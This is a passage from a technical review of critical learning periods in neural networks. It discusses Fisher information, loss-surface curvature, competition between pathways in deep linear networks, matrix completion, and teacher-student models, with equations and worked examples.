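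Randomly labeled images did severe damage in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but the training method differed from that of Igl and colleagues, who used weight decay and momentum. When Liu and colleagues used both, they also found almost no loss, 88.9% against 89.1%. Memorization seems to do the most damage when nothing in later training pushes the network away from the memorizing solution. Weight decay and momentum did not protect Igl and colleagues' networks from mediocre features, but those networks were trained at a constant learning rate of 0.0003. At that rate, weight decay shrinks old weights over 300 times more slowly than at 0.1, and larger updates might have repaired more of the damage.

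Memorization can do harm even when the labels are correct. When Igl and colleagues started with a small set of correctly labeled images and added the rest gradually, test error rose to 23.4%, higher than with either kind of wrong label. Pawlak likewise found that training first on 2% of the images, all clean, did more damage than the image corruptions.

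## Fisher information and the fall in plasticity

The reuse of old features would explain why a damaged network stays damaged, but not why forty epochs of blur do much less harm late in training. Achille and colleagues looked for a change inside the network that would mark the end of the critical period. In a developing brain, researchers can count the connections between cells as they form and disappear. An artificial network keeps the same connections throughout training, so Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to measure how much the network's output depends on them. If changing a weight hardly affects the output, the network is barely using that connection.

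### Definition and estimation

Let $p_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for picture $x$. Adding a small change $\delta$ to the weights alters these probabilities slightly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is zero only if they are identical. Averaged over the pictures, the divergence that a small change causes is approximately

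$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{w+\delta}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_w(y \mid x)\bigr) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\bigl[\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)\;\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)^\top\bigr]$$

The first $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training pictures, and the second averages over labels sampled from the network's predicted probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)$ lists how fast the log-probability of a label changes as each weight changes. Multiplying it by its transpose gives a matrix with one row and one column per weight. Each diagonal entry measures the effect of changing one weight alone, and the other entries measure how much changes to two weights reinforce or cancel each other.

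For a network with ten million weights, this matrix has a hundred trillion entries. Achille and colleagues therefore used its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which simplifies to an average squared gradient length:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\bigl[\,\|\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)\|^2\,\bigr]$$

The trace measures overall sensitivity. If every weight receives independent random noise of variance $\epsilon^2$, the expected divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$. To estimate the trace, one samples a label for a training picture from the network's predictions, computes the gradient of that label's log-probability, squares the gradient's length, and averages the result over many pictures. Adding up the diagonal entries for one layer's weights gives that layer's share of the trace.

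This calculation does not use the correct labels, unlike a common shortcut called the "empirical Fisher", which can behave quite differently. Researchers in continual learning also use Fisher information to find which weights a network needs for earlier tasks, as in elastic weight consolidation. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) points out that the most common method in that field is even cruder than the empirical Fisher. Values from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

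### A network with two weights

A toy example shows how the trace can change during training. It is only an illustration, and no one measured it in a real network. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and converts the result into the probability of label 1:

$$p = \sigma(abx), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $x = 1$, the gradient of the log-probability of label $y$ is $(y-p)$ times the vector $(b, a)$. If $y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the average of $(y-p)^2$ is $p(1-p)$. The trace is therefore

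$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = p(1-p)\,(a^2+b^2)$$

If the correct label is always 1, training makes both weights grow:

| $a = b$ | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | $a^2+b^2$ | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.250 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 8 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 12.5 | 0.02 |

The trace rises at first because the weights are growing, and peaks at about 0.45 when $p$ is about 0.82. It then falls because the network's predictions become more confident, without the network losing any connections or anything it had learned. A falling trace is therefore weak evidence that a network is reorganizing itself.

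### Two phases of training

Achille and colleagues found that the information in the weights, as measured by the trace of the Fisher information matrix, rose steeply while test accuracy was climbing, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy continued to improve slightly. They call the rise the memorization phase, although it occurs in ordinary training and doesn't require random labels. They call the fall the reorganization or forgetting phase, and interpret it as the network shedding redundant connections and discarding irrelevant detail. They measured this mainly in ResNets, because the trace is noisy in networks with a rougher loss surface. An approximate log-determinant of the matrix, which also reflects the off-diagonal entries, rose and fell in the same way.

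Sensitivity to blur rose and fell in step with the trace. To compare the two, Achille and colleagues took the sensitivity $S_k(t)$ from the sliding-window protocol, for windows of 40 and 60 epochs, and fitted

$$\mathrm{tr}\,F(t) \approx A\,e^{\,C S_k(t)} + B$$

The constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ can stretch or bend the sensitivity curve, but they cannot move its peak to a different epoch, so the agreement in timing is a real finding. It is also surprising, because the trace comes from a single control run, whereas each point on the sensitivity curve comes from the final test error of a different network that had a deficit. Gradients for the correct labels are an obvious alternative measure, but their average size and spread showed no clear trend and did not match the sensitivity.

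In a network trained on blurred pictures, the trace rose and stayed well above the control's, even after the pictures became sharp. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network had to memorize labels case by case, which takes more information. Another possible reason, suggested by the toy example, is that a network that classifies less well may also be less confident.

### From the middle layers to the top

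The layer-by-layer results come from the All-CNN. In a control run, most of the Fisher information was in the middle layers, which process structures of intermediate size. When the images were blurred until epoch 100, much more of it was in the top layers. That makes sense, because blur leaves the lower and middle layers little to process.

If the blur ended early, the top layers quickly lost much of their share of the Fisher information and the middle layers gained. If it ended late, the shares stayed almost the same through all the training on sharp pictures, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped. Achille and colleagues call the ability to redistribute Fisher information among layers *information plasticity*, and in their account the critical period ends when the network loses it.

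Other deficits fit the account fairly well. Upside-down pictures, which do no lasting harm, left the distribution of information across layers unchanged. Pure noise put much more of the information in the lower layers than in the higher ones. Achille and colleagues suggest this may be why networks recover from noise more easily than from blur. The term "information plasticity" describes the observed redistribution but doesn't explain why it stops.

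### A narrow passage into a wide valley

Achille and colleagues looked for an explanation in the shape of the loss surface. The Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the surface curves in each direction. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) found that the two matrices had nearly the same trace throughout training on image tasks. High Fisher information therefore corresponds to a narrow part of the surface, where a small change in the weights can raise the loss a lot.

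In this picture, a network learns useful features by passing through narrow bottlenecks, then enters a wide, flat valley. The data available during the crossing determine which valley it enters. The network can still take a different route if the data change before it has crossed, but after that it is trapped in the valley it entered.

Two related papers develop the idea. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) derives a formula in which the chance of reaching a solution depends on curvature and gradient noise as well as the loss, and suggests that this dependence can create barriers to learning a new task. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) reports separate bumps in Fisher information as a network learns features of increasing complexity, as one would expect if each feature had its own bottleneck.

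A series of bottlenecks would also help explain why the damage increases smoothly with the length of the blur. Achille and colleagues point out that this is hard to square with a simpler explanation, that blur pushes the network towards a single bad solution. In that case, the network should either end up there or escape completely.

The claim that the network is trapped is less well supported. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay on or off after the critical period and found that the weights still moved considerably, although test accuracy hardly changed, so a network can evidently move far within its valley. Pawlak nearly closed the accuracy gap left by blur by resetting the learning rate, so at least in that experiment the network was confined to its valley only while its steps were small.

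### Confidence, scale and timing

The match between Fisher information and sensitivity to blur leaves open what the trace is measuring. One candidate is confidence, as in the toy example. For a network that outputs class probabilities, the Fisher matrix has the form

$$F = \mathbb{E}\bigl[J^\top \Lambda J\bigr]$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's raw class scores with respect to its weights. The matrix $\Lambda$ depends only on the predicted probabilities, and shrinks to zero as the probability of one class approaches 1. In the toy example, $J$ is $(b, a)$ and $\Lambda$ is $p(1-p)$. Golatkar and colleagues report that the size of $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$, which leaves out $\Lambda$, stayed roughly constant during training while the Fisher information changed. This suggests that much of the fall reflects the network's growing confidence. It doesn't explain the initial rise,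 since greater confidence tends to lower the trace and growing weights should have increased $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$.

The experiments in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) are consistent with this. Sharpness, the maximum curvature of the loss in any direction, dropped at the end of training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The paper attributes the drop to the use of cross-entropy.

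The trace also depends on how the weights are scaled. In the toy network, $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ give the same predictions as $a = b = 1$, because only the product matters, but the trace is 19.7 instead of 0.39, fifty times as large. The problem comes from taking the trace, not from the Fisher matrix as a whole. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) states the theorem that the Fisher norm of a given change to the network is the same under any parameterization. The trace lacks this property because it gives equal importance to a one-unit change in every weight.

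Weight scale matters for the layer-by-layer results because the All-CNN used batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. Doubling all the weights in a normalized layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged but divides that layer's part of the trace by four. A layer could therefore lose Fisher information just because its weights had grown. Scale is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since blur and noise shifted the information in different directions, but Achille and colleagues did not rule out a partial effect.

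The timing suggests a link, but many properties of a network change quickly in the first epochs and slowly afterwards. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) defined the end of a critical period differently, as the point when computationally intensive data augmentation could stop without reducing accuracy. They located this point without using Fisher information, by measuring how far the weight vector had rotated from its random starting direction and finding the epoch at which the rotation slowed to a fixed rate. Stopping augmentation at that epoch cut training time by up to 60% with a negligible drop in accuracy.

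To show that Fisher information causes the critical period, researchers would have to change the Fisher information and see whether the damage from a deficit also changed. Jastrzębski and colleagues came closest by adding to the loss a penalty on an estimate of the trace of the Fisher information matrix, but they did not test early deficits. The penalty affected final accuracy, though studies disagree on whether a high early peak in the trace helps or hurts generalization. Penalizing gradients computed with uniformly random labels worked about as well, so the trace itself may not be what matters.

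### Counting the directions of curvature

Recent research on curvature is mostly about networks that learn one task after another and eventually fail to fit new training data, but in the label experiments only generalization suffered. The curvature research is therefore relevant to Fisher information as a measure of plasticity in general, and only indirectly to critical periods.

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) also links plasticity to curvature, but uses all of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, instead of the trace. The researchers trained a network on a long sequence of ImageNet tasks and measured the eigenvalues at the start of each new task. At task 50, the network still had noticeable curvature in many directions. By task 300, all but a few isolated eigenvalues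 were near zero.

The number of curved directions matters because gradient descent corrects errors slowly along flat ones. In the earlier linear-regression example, a hundred updates removed nearly all of an error, but with a thousandth of the curvature they would remove only about 1% of it. Prakash and colleagues derive a corresponding condition for a simplified network, where success depends on how much of the error lies in directions curved enough to correct within the allotted updates. This can't be determined from the trace, which is the same for a hundred directions of curvature 1 as for a single direction of curvature 100.

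One regularizer combined weight decay with a penalty that keeps the network's features diverse, and it preserved both the eigenvalues and the ability to learn. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the regularizer changes much in the network besides its curvature. *SingularClip* (2026) also aims to maintain plasticity by preventing this kind of collapse.

Other experiments show that the number of curved directions does not by itself reliably indicate whether a network can still learn. In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) looked for pairs of networks in which a proposed indicator behaved similarly but the ability to learn differed. One network, trained with weight decay, kept a high Hessian rank (roughly the number of directions with appreciable curvature), but its accuracy fell to about 10%. Another, trained with a regularizer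 that keeps the weights near their initial distribution, had a similar rank and stayed at about 65%. The paper reports comparable counterexamples for sharpness, weight size and gradient size.

Their own explanation is that updates become too large relative to the noise in the gradient and the fluctuations in curvature. In their tests, shrinking the steps accordingly restored learning, whereas in Pawlak's experiments larger steps repaired the damage from blur. The two failures evidently need different remedies, which is another reason not to expect one measure of plasticity to cover both.

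In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) compared such measures. They saved networks at many points in a long sequence of tasks and measured how much further training reduced each one's loss on a new task. They checked how often each measure correctly predicted which of two saved networks was more trainable. Guessing would be right half the time. The regression task had slowly changing inputs, and Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of the digits in a new order for each task. The last column gives results for pictures of clothing with shuffled pixels, which the networks had not been trained on before.

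| Measure | Regression, 100 updates | Permuted MNIST, 100 updates | Permuted clothing, 1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98% | 90% | 97% |
| Effective rank of the features | 70% | 87% | 89% |
| Hessian rank | 75% | 72% | 85% |
| Fraction of active units | 68% | 39% | 53% |

Optimization readiness, Wang and colleagues' own measure, combines the squared size of the gradient, relative to the loss, with how consistent the gradient is between batches. On the clothing pictures, the squared size of the gradient alone gave the right prediction 96.5% of the time, so this simple quantity accounted for most of the predictive power there. The same kind of quantity showed no useful trend in the blur experiments. This may be because Achille and colleagues tracked gradients on the data the network was currently learning, while Wang and colleagues measured them on the data it was about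 to learn. The Fisher trace in a control run has the same limitation, since it comes from a network that never switched from blurred to sharp pictures.

Neither comparison included the Fisher trace itself, and researchers who do use it disagree about how to interpret it. Achille and colleagues interpret a low trace late in training as a sign that the network has lost information plasticity. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) associates a low, stable trace with a flatter, more robust solution that is better able to keep learning. Researchers are also still studying when curvature in the loss surface represents statistical information at all, as in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026).

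### Explanations that do without the trace

A network can also be trapped more literally than the bottleneck picture requires. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent can move the weights within certain regions of weight space but cannot leave those regions, whatever the data. In one kind of region, some units are saturated, so their incoming weights receive no gradient. In another, groups of units have become exact copies of one another and receive matching updates, so they remain copies and the network behaves like a smaller one. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the Fisher matrix degenerates at points like these, because changing the weights in some directions has no effect on the output. The trap would therefore be detectable in the full matrix but might not be in its trace.

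To test this, Joudaki and colleagues enlarged trained networks by duplicating their units. Ordinary training kept the copies identical, but in fully connected networks a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient started to separate them. The experiment shows that such traps persist, but it doesn't show that early blur leads a network into one, because the researchers created the copies deliberately.

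Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, propose that the steps simply become too small to replace old features. In a network with normalized layers, what matters is the learning rate relative to the size of the weights. For plain gradient descent this effective learning rate is

$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\alpha}{\|w\|^2}$$

so it falls as the weights grow, even if $\alpha$ stays constant. Raising it again made the networks change their features more quickly. This account may overlap with the Fisher account, because doubling the weights of a fully normalized network divides both the effective learning rate and the Fisher trace by four. Part of the fall in the trace could therefore be a sign of shrinking steps.

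Deep linear networks are a simpler test case because they have no non-linear functions. Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in these networks when training them with a squared-error loss and a constant learning rate. They didn't measure Fisher information, but a small example suggests how it would change. Squared error is usually interpreted as treating the output as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, so the network never becomes more confident and $\Lambda$ stays constant. In a linear version of the two-weight example, the trace would be proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which rises as the network learns from small initial weights and then levels off. If the same holds in their larger networks, a critical period can occur without a fall in Fisher information.

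## Competition between pathways in deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no non-linear functions between its layers, so multiplying its weight matrices together gives a single layer with the same effect. Its output is always a weighted sum of the inputs, so it classifies photographs poorly. But theorists can write equations for how it trains, and sometimes solve them exactly.

### Why depth changes the course of learning

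Although the output is linear in the input, learning is not linear in time. Suppose a network has one input and one output, and has to learn to multiply the input by $s$. If it has a single weight $w$ and takes small steps, gradient descent changes $w$ at the rate $s-w$. Learning is fastest at the start and slows down as the error shrinks. A two-layer network multiplies the input by a weight $p$ and then by a weight $q$, and its weights change at the rates

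$$\frac{dp}{dt} = q\,(s-pq), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = p\,(s-pq)$$

Each weight now affects how fast the other one changes. If both start small and equal, their product $u = pq$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

The speed of learning therefore depends on how much the network has already learned, as well as on the remaining error. Progress is very slow at first, then rapid, and levels off as $u$ approaches $s$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the whole curve from a starting value $u_0$:

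$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

Time here is in units that absorb the learning rate.

The same equation describes larger networks, one feature at a time. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into features. Each feature links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its size $s$ is the strength of that link. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and the starting weights line up with the features, each feature follows the curve independently, with its own $s$.

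Larger features are learned first. Starting from a strength of 0.01, a feature of size 10 reaches half its final strength at about $t = 0.35$, and a feature of size 1 at about $t = 2.3$. In a one-layer network, both would reach half strength at about $t = 0.7$. Saxe and colleagues found that the curves also matched networks that started from small random weights reasonably well, and even a non-linear network on the same task, though they expected the non-linear match to depend on the task.

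A shared layer makes learning about one input depend on another because a single feature can involve several inputs. Suppose the correct output is the sum of two inputs. Both inputs then belong to one feature of size $\sqrt{2}$, and starting from 0.01, the network learns half of the correct weight for the first input by $t = 1.75$. If the second input is missing, the feature has size 1, and the network reaches the same point at $t = 2.3$, about 30% later, even though the first input is as informative as before.

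In a 2022 paper, Kleinman and colleagues disabled one of several inputs to a two-layer linear network early in training, which prevented the network from learning to use another input. Disabling the same input had no such effect in a one-layer network.

In a linear network, however, this interference is temporary. Saxe and colleagues note that the loss surface has no suboptimal local minima, only saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. Gradient descent can therefore still reach the best linear map once the missing input returns. Any lasting effect must be in how the network divides the computation internally, or in cases where the data don't determine a unique best map.

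### Two pathways and one feature

In their 2023 paper, Kleinman and colleagues studied how a network divides work internally, using a network with two parallel pathways. Each pathway passes the same input through $D$ linear layers, and the network adds their outputs. To create the deficit, they temporarily blocked pathway b.

Blocking a pathway here means that its weights stop changing, but the network still adds in the output the pathway already produces. When b is blocked, pathway a therefore has to learn only the part of the task that b does not already do. This is more like switching off learning in one pathway than sewing an eye shut, although Kleinman and colleagues show that it is equivalent to removing b's input and adjusting the target to compensate.

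Let $k_a$ and $k_b$ be the strengths with which the two pathways represent a feature of size $S$. The equation is simplest if the layers within each pathway are balanced, meaning that each multiplies the feature by the same factor, $k^{1/D}$. Changing one layer's factor slightly changes $k$ by $k^{1-1/D}$ times as much. That multiplier also appears in the gradient for the layer, so it counts twice, and there are $D$ layers to add up. Up to a time constant, each pathway therefore obeys

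$$\frac{dk}{dt} = D\,k^{\,2-2/D}\,(S - k_a - k_b)$$

The bracketed term is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned. The pathways compete because this term is the same for both, so whatever one learns reduces the error that drives learning in the other.

Take a feature of size $S = 10$, with both pathways starting at 0.01. Without a deficit, each pathway ends up with 5. Now suppose that b stays blocked until $k_a$ reaches 1, and that both pathways then train for as long as they like. There is no need to follow the curves through time to find the final split, because one quantity that compares the pathways stays constant after the block ends:

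| Depth $D$ | Conserved quantity | Value when the block ends | Final split, a to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $k_a - k_b$ | 0.99 | 5.5 to 4.5 |
| 2 | $k_a / k_b$ | 100 | 9.90 to 0.10 |
| 3 | $k_b^{-1/3} - k_a^{-1/3}$ | 3.64 | 9.986 to 0.014 |

Each final split follows from the conserved quantity and the requirement that the two strengths add up to 10. The depth-3 entry is one case of a rule that *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves for every depth above 2.

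At depth 1, both pathways grow at the same speed, so the difference in strength between pathway a and pathway b stays at 0.99. At depth 2, each pathway grows in proportion to its strength, so a remains a hundred times as strong as b. At depth 3, the stronger pathway grows faster relative to its strength, so a goes from a hundred times as strong as b to almost seven hundred times.

At depths greater than 1, the same lead matters much less if it arises later. Suppose that both pathways have already reached 4 when the block begins, and that it ends when $k_a$ reaches 4.99. Pathway a has again gained 0.99, while b has stayed at 4. The final split is now 5.5 to 4.5 at depth 1, 5.55 to 4.45 at depth 2 and 5.57 to 4.43 at depth 3. Timing therefore makes no difference at depth 1, but the deeper networks have a critical period, since an early block damages b far more than a late one.

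Longer training does not help b recover, because once the two strengths add up to 10, the error is zero and neither pathway changes. Annealing the learning rate was hard to exclude as an explanation for the effect with blurred images, but it cannot explain the effect in this model, because with small steps the learning rate affects only how quickly the network reaches the final split.

### Early, middle and late blocking

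Kleinman and colleagues first tested the effect by simulating equations like these for a single feature of size 10, with depths from 2 to 13 and many random starting points. With b blocked for the first 15 epochs, a learned more of the feature, and the imbalance grew with depth. A block of the same length starting at epoch 100 had a negligible effect. These simulations mostly began with unbalanced layers, but starting with small balanced ones gave similar results.

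They then trained a real linear network with two four-layer pathways, at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The task had several features of different sizes, and the block lasted 150 epochs:

- When the block began at epoch 0, pathway a learned every feature and b learned almost nothing, even after the block ended.
- When it began at epoch 400, the pathways had already learned the larger features and shared them equally. Only the four smallest features, which neither had yet learned, ended up in a.
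- When it began at epoch 750, the pathways shared all the features equally.

The result for the middle block suggests that each feature has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that feature, so the sizes of the features in the data determine when the network is vulnerable and to what. Non-linear versions of the network (tanh or ReLU) behaved much the same way, except that with ReLU the middle block also slightly affected features that were already partly learned.

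Pathway b could have failed to recover because it had lost the ability to learn, or because there was nothing left for it to learn. Kleinman and colleagues tested these explanations with a lesion, modeled on Guillery's experiment on animals with one eye closed. They blocked b for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented a from representing the second-largest feature. When the block ended, b learned that feature and none of the others. This showed that b could still learn, and that it had failed to recover without the lesion because no error remained. This explanation differs from a loss of information plasticity, in which the network can no longer reorganize itself even though errors remain.

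None of these blocks permanently harmed the network's output when both pathways were intact. Whether the split is 5 to 5 or 9.986 to 0.014, the total is 10 and the predictions are the same. The network has a critical period only in the sense that a temporary deficit changes its final representation. The change would affect performance if something later disabled pathway a, since b would supply almost none of the feature.

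A deep network can divide a feature unevenly between its pathways without any deficit, because small differences in the starting weights have the same effect as a short block. If a starts at 0.02 and b at 0.01, the final split is 5.005 to 4.995 at depth 1, 6.67 to 3.33 at depth 2 and 9.66 to 0.34 at depth 3. Kim and Lee call this a "winner-takes-all" outcome. When Kleinman and colleagues used random starting points, neither pathway dominated on average, but individual networks may still have divided the feature unevenly. An early block in a deep network may mainly determine which pathway dominates, rather than whether one does.

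### What larger steps do

The conserved quantities depend on the steps being small. Kim and Lee show that large steps can undo the imbalance, for a reason that involves the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent cannot settle at a point where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, because each step then overshoots by more than the last error. In the two-pathway model, the maximum curvature at a solution is

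$$\lambda = D\left(k_a^{\,2-2/D} + k_b^{\,2-2/D}\right)$$

For depths above 2, $\lambda$ is largest when one pathway has the whole feature and smallest when the pathways share it equally. In the depth-3 example with $S = 10$, it is about 65 for a one-pathway solution and 51 for an even split. The one-pathway solution is therefore unstable at learning rates above about 0.031, while the even split remains stable up to about 0.039. At depth 2, $\lambda$ is 20 for every split, so this mechanism would not favor sharing.

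In Kim and Lee's simulations, training at such high learning rates had two phases. At first, one pathway became stronger than the other, as the small-step theory predicts. As that pathway approached the full strength of the feature, the network's error began to oscillate instead of decaying, and the oscillations gradually transferred strength to the other pathway. The transfer stopped once the curvature fell to the stability limit, so intermediate rates produced only partial sharing. The same two phases appeared in a three-layer network with two pathways and a tanh function.

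They gave one pathway a slightly larger starting weight rather than blocking a pathway. But when a block ends in this model, the network is in the same position as one that started with unequal pathways, so large enough steps should repair the damage too. The range of suitable learning rates is narrow, and rates that are too high can make the weights overshoot zero and disrupt the process. Kleinman and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for their single-feature simulations, about thirty times too small for this repair at depth 3. Their conclusion that critical periods do not depend on details of optimization is therefore too strong. Critical periods in this model require steps that are small relative to the curvature, though not a falling learning rate.

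### Filling in a matrix

A deficit can harm a linear network's predictions only if the training data leave some of them undetermined. Kleinman and colleagues studied this with matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table from the known ones, such as predicting how viewers would rate films they have not seen.

The problem is solvable only if the table has a simple structure, which usually means low rank. In a table of rank 5, every row is a weighted sum of the same five patterns. A 100-by-100 table has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 5, just 975 independent numbers specify it. A few thousand known entries may then be enough to recover the rest.

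Kleinman and colleagues represented the table as a product of 100-by-100 matrices, $W = W_D \cdots W_1$, which is a deep linear network with no limit on the rank of $W$. They trained it to match the known entries and then measured its error over the whole table. Many tables match the known entries exactly, so this error depends on which one training produces.

Training from small weights tends to produce a table of low rank, and Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) found in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that this tendency gets stronger with depth. This happens because the growth law from the two-pathway model also applies to the features of a single table, so large features grow quickly and small ones barely change. If a few large features are enough to fit the known entries, the error disappears before the small ones can grow. The advantage is lost if the network starts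 from larger weights, as it does when it has already trained on something else.

To create the deficit, the researchers first trained the network on a table of rank 10, then switched to a different table of rank 5 for 30,000 more epochs. The network saw 2,000 entries of each table, in the same positions. If they switched tables within about 10,000 epochs, before a depth-3 network had learned many of the first table's features, the network found a low-rank solution and predicted the missing entries well. If they switched later, extra features remained in the solution and the predictions were worse. Training first on a table of rank 2 or rank 5 did no harm, so the damage depends on the first task being more complex than the second.

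This experiment used the removal protocol, so it does not show whether the same deficit would do less harm if introduced later. Starting from smaller weights made the harmless period longer, presumably because the features of the first table took longer to emerge, but it also increased the damage from a long deficit.

When the network was trained on 3,000 or 4,000 known table entries instead of 2,000, even a long deficit no longer affected the final error. With 4,000 entries, the network ended up with exactly five features no matter when the switch occurred. The extra entries presumably rule out most of the wrong tables that would fit the smaller set. Linear regression depends on the data in the same way.

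Kleinman and colleagues also tested a deficit in which the network at first saw only 1,000 entries of the final table and saw the rest later. This made the solution worse when the full set had 1,250 or 1,500 entries. The deficit resembles a warm start on part of the training data, except that every step here follows known equations.

### Does depth make the harm worse?

Kleinman and colleagues report that deeper networks were more sensitive to early training in both kinds of experiment. A depth-1 network's predictions were equally bad with or without the deficit, because it learns each entry separately and never updates its predictions for the missing ones. The deficit affected depth-2 networks, and depth-3 networks even more.

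However, they measured the error relative to that of a network trained without the deficit, and in the rank experiment this baseline differed enormously:

| Depth | Error without the deficit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.0001 |

Adding 0.001 to each error would multiply the depth-3 error by eleven but raise the depth-2 error by only 2%. The depth-3 network could therefore have a larger relative increase in error and still be far more accurate than the depth-2 network.

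Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained networks of depth 2 to 5 on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 table, then on 3,000 entries that included the original ones. They continued each phase until the training loss fell below a threshold, rather than for a fixed number of updates. The depth-2 networks were harmed most, and the deeper ones largely avoided the harm. Shin and Yun attribute the disagreement to the earlier experiments' relative measure and fixed length of training. If they are right, some of the damage to deeper networks in those experiments may have been slow recovery that was still under way when training stopped.

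As in the other paper, Kleinman and colleagues saw no lasting harm from the rank-10 deficit at depth 3 with 3,000 entries in the final task.

Shin and Yun also explain why depth 2 is vulnerable, using a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose its true entries are all 1, so it has rank 1, but the network first sees only the two on the diagonal. These share no row or column, so a depth-2 network that starts with small diagonal weights learns them as two separate problems. It ends with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is a table of rank 2:

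$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? \\ ? & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second phase, the network is also trained on the top-right entry. The only rank-1 table consistent with the three known entries has a 1 in the bottom-left corner. Shin and Yun prove that the network learns to fit the three entries but predicts a negative value for the bottom-left corner throughout this phase. Training longer doesn't correct this, because the error on the known entries falls to zero exponentially fast.

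They trace the problem to the large weights left by the first phase. With large weights, a small change is enough to fit the new entry, so the network stops at a nearby solution that still has high rank. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in image networks that had memorized random labels.

With three or more layers, all the entries usually depend on the same middle weights, so the network does not learn the diagonal entries separately. It therefore tends to reach a low-rank solution even in the first phase, and has less to undo in the second. Shin and Yun's proofs assume infinitesimal steps and mostly special starting weights, but their experiments with random starting weights showed the same trend.

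Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend mainly on depth and on the structure of the data. The evidence for data structure is strong, since feature sizes determine which features a block affects, and the harm in matrix completion disappears when enough entries are known. The evidence on depth is more mixed. An effect on the representation clearly requires at least two layers and grows with depth, provided the steps are small. Whether adding layers worsens the harm to generalization depends on how researchers measure that harm and how long they train the network.

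### A teacher and a student

*A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) presents a non-linear model that can still be analysed exactly. A fixed two-layer network, the teacher, produces the correct label for each random input, and a second two-layer network, the student, trains to reproduce those labels. When the number of inputs is very large, differential equations describe the student's error exactly during and after a deficit.

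One deficit gives the student a slightly wrong teacher at first. If $W^*$ holds the true teacher's first-layer weights and $Z$ is random noise, the wrong teacher has the weights

$$\tilde{W} = \gamma W^* + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,Z$$

The overlap $\gamma$ is 1 if the two teachers are identical. Lee and colleagues trained students for a million steps on a wrong teacher with an overlap of 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95, and then for four million steps on the true teacher. All of these students stopped improving much earlier than one trained only on the true teacher for four million steps, although they had already learned most of the task from the wrong teacher.

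The proposed reason is that a student does well when each of its hidden units specializes in imitating one of the teacher's. If the deficit ends before the units have fully specialized, the student learns the true task much more slowly. The damage might therefore shrink with enough further training, and it is not clear from this experiment that it is permanent.

The other deficit freezes some of the student's hidden units, much as blocking freezes a pathway. If the deficit lasts beyond a certain time, the frozen units never become active after they are released, and the student behaves like a smaller network. As in the two-pathway model, this is probably because the other units have already learned the task and left too little error for the released units to learn from.

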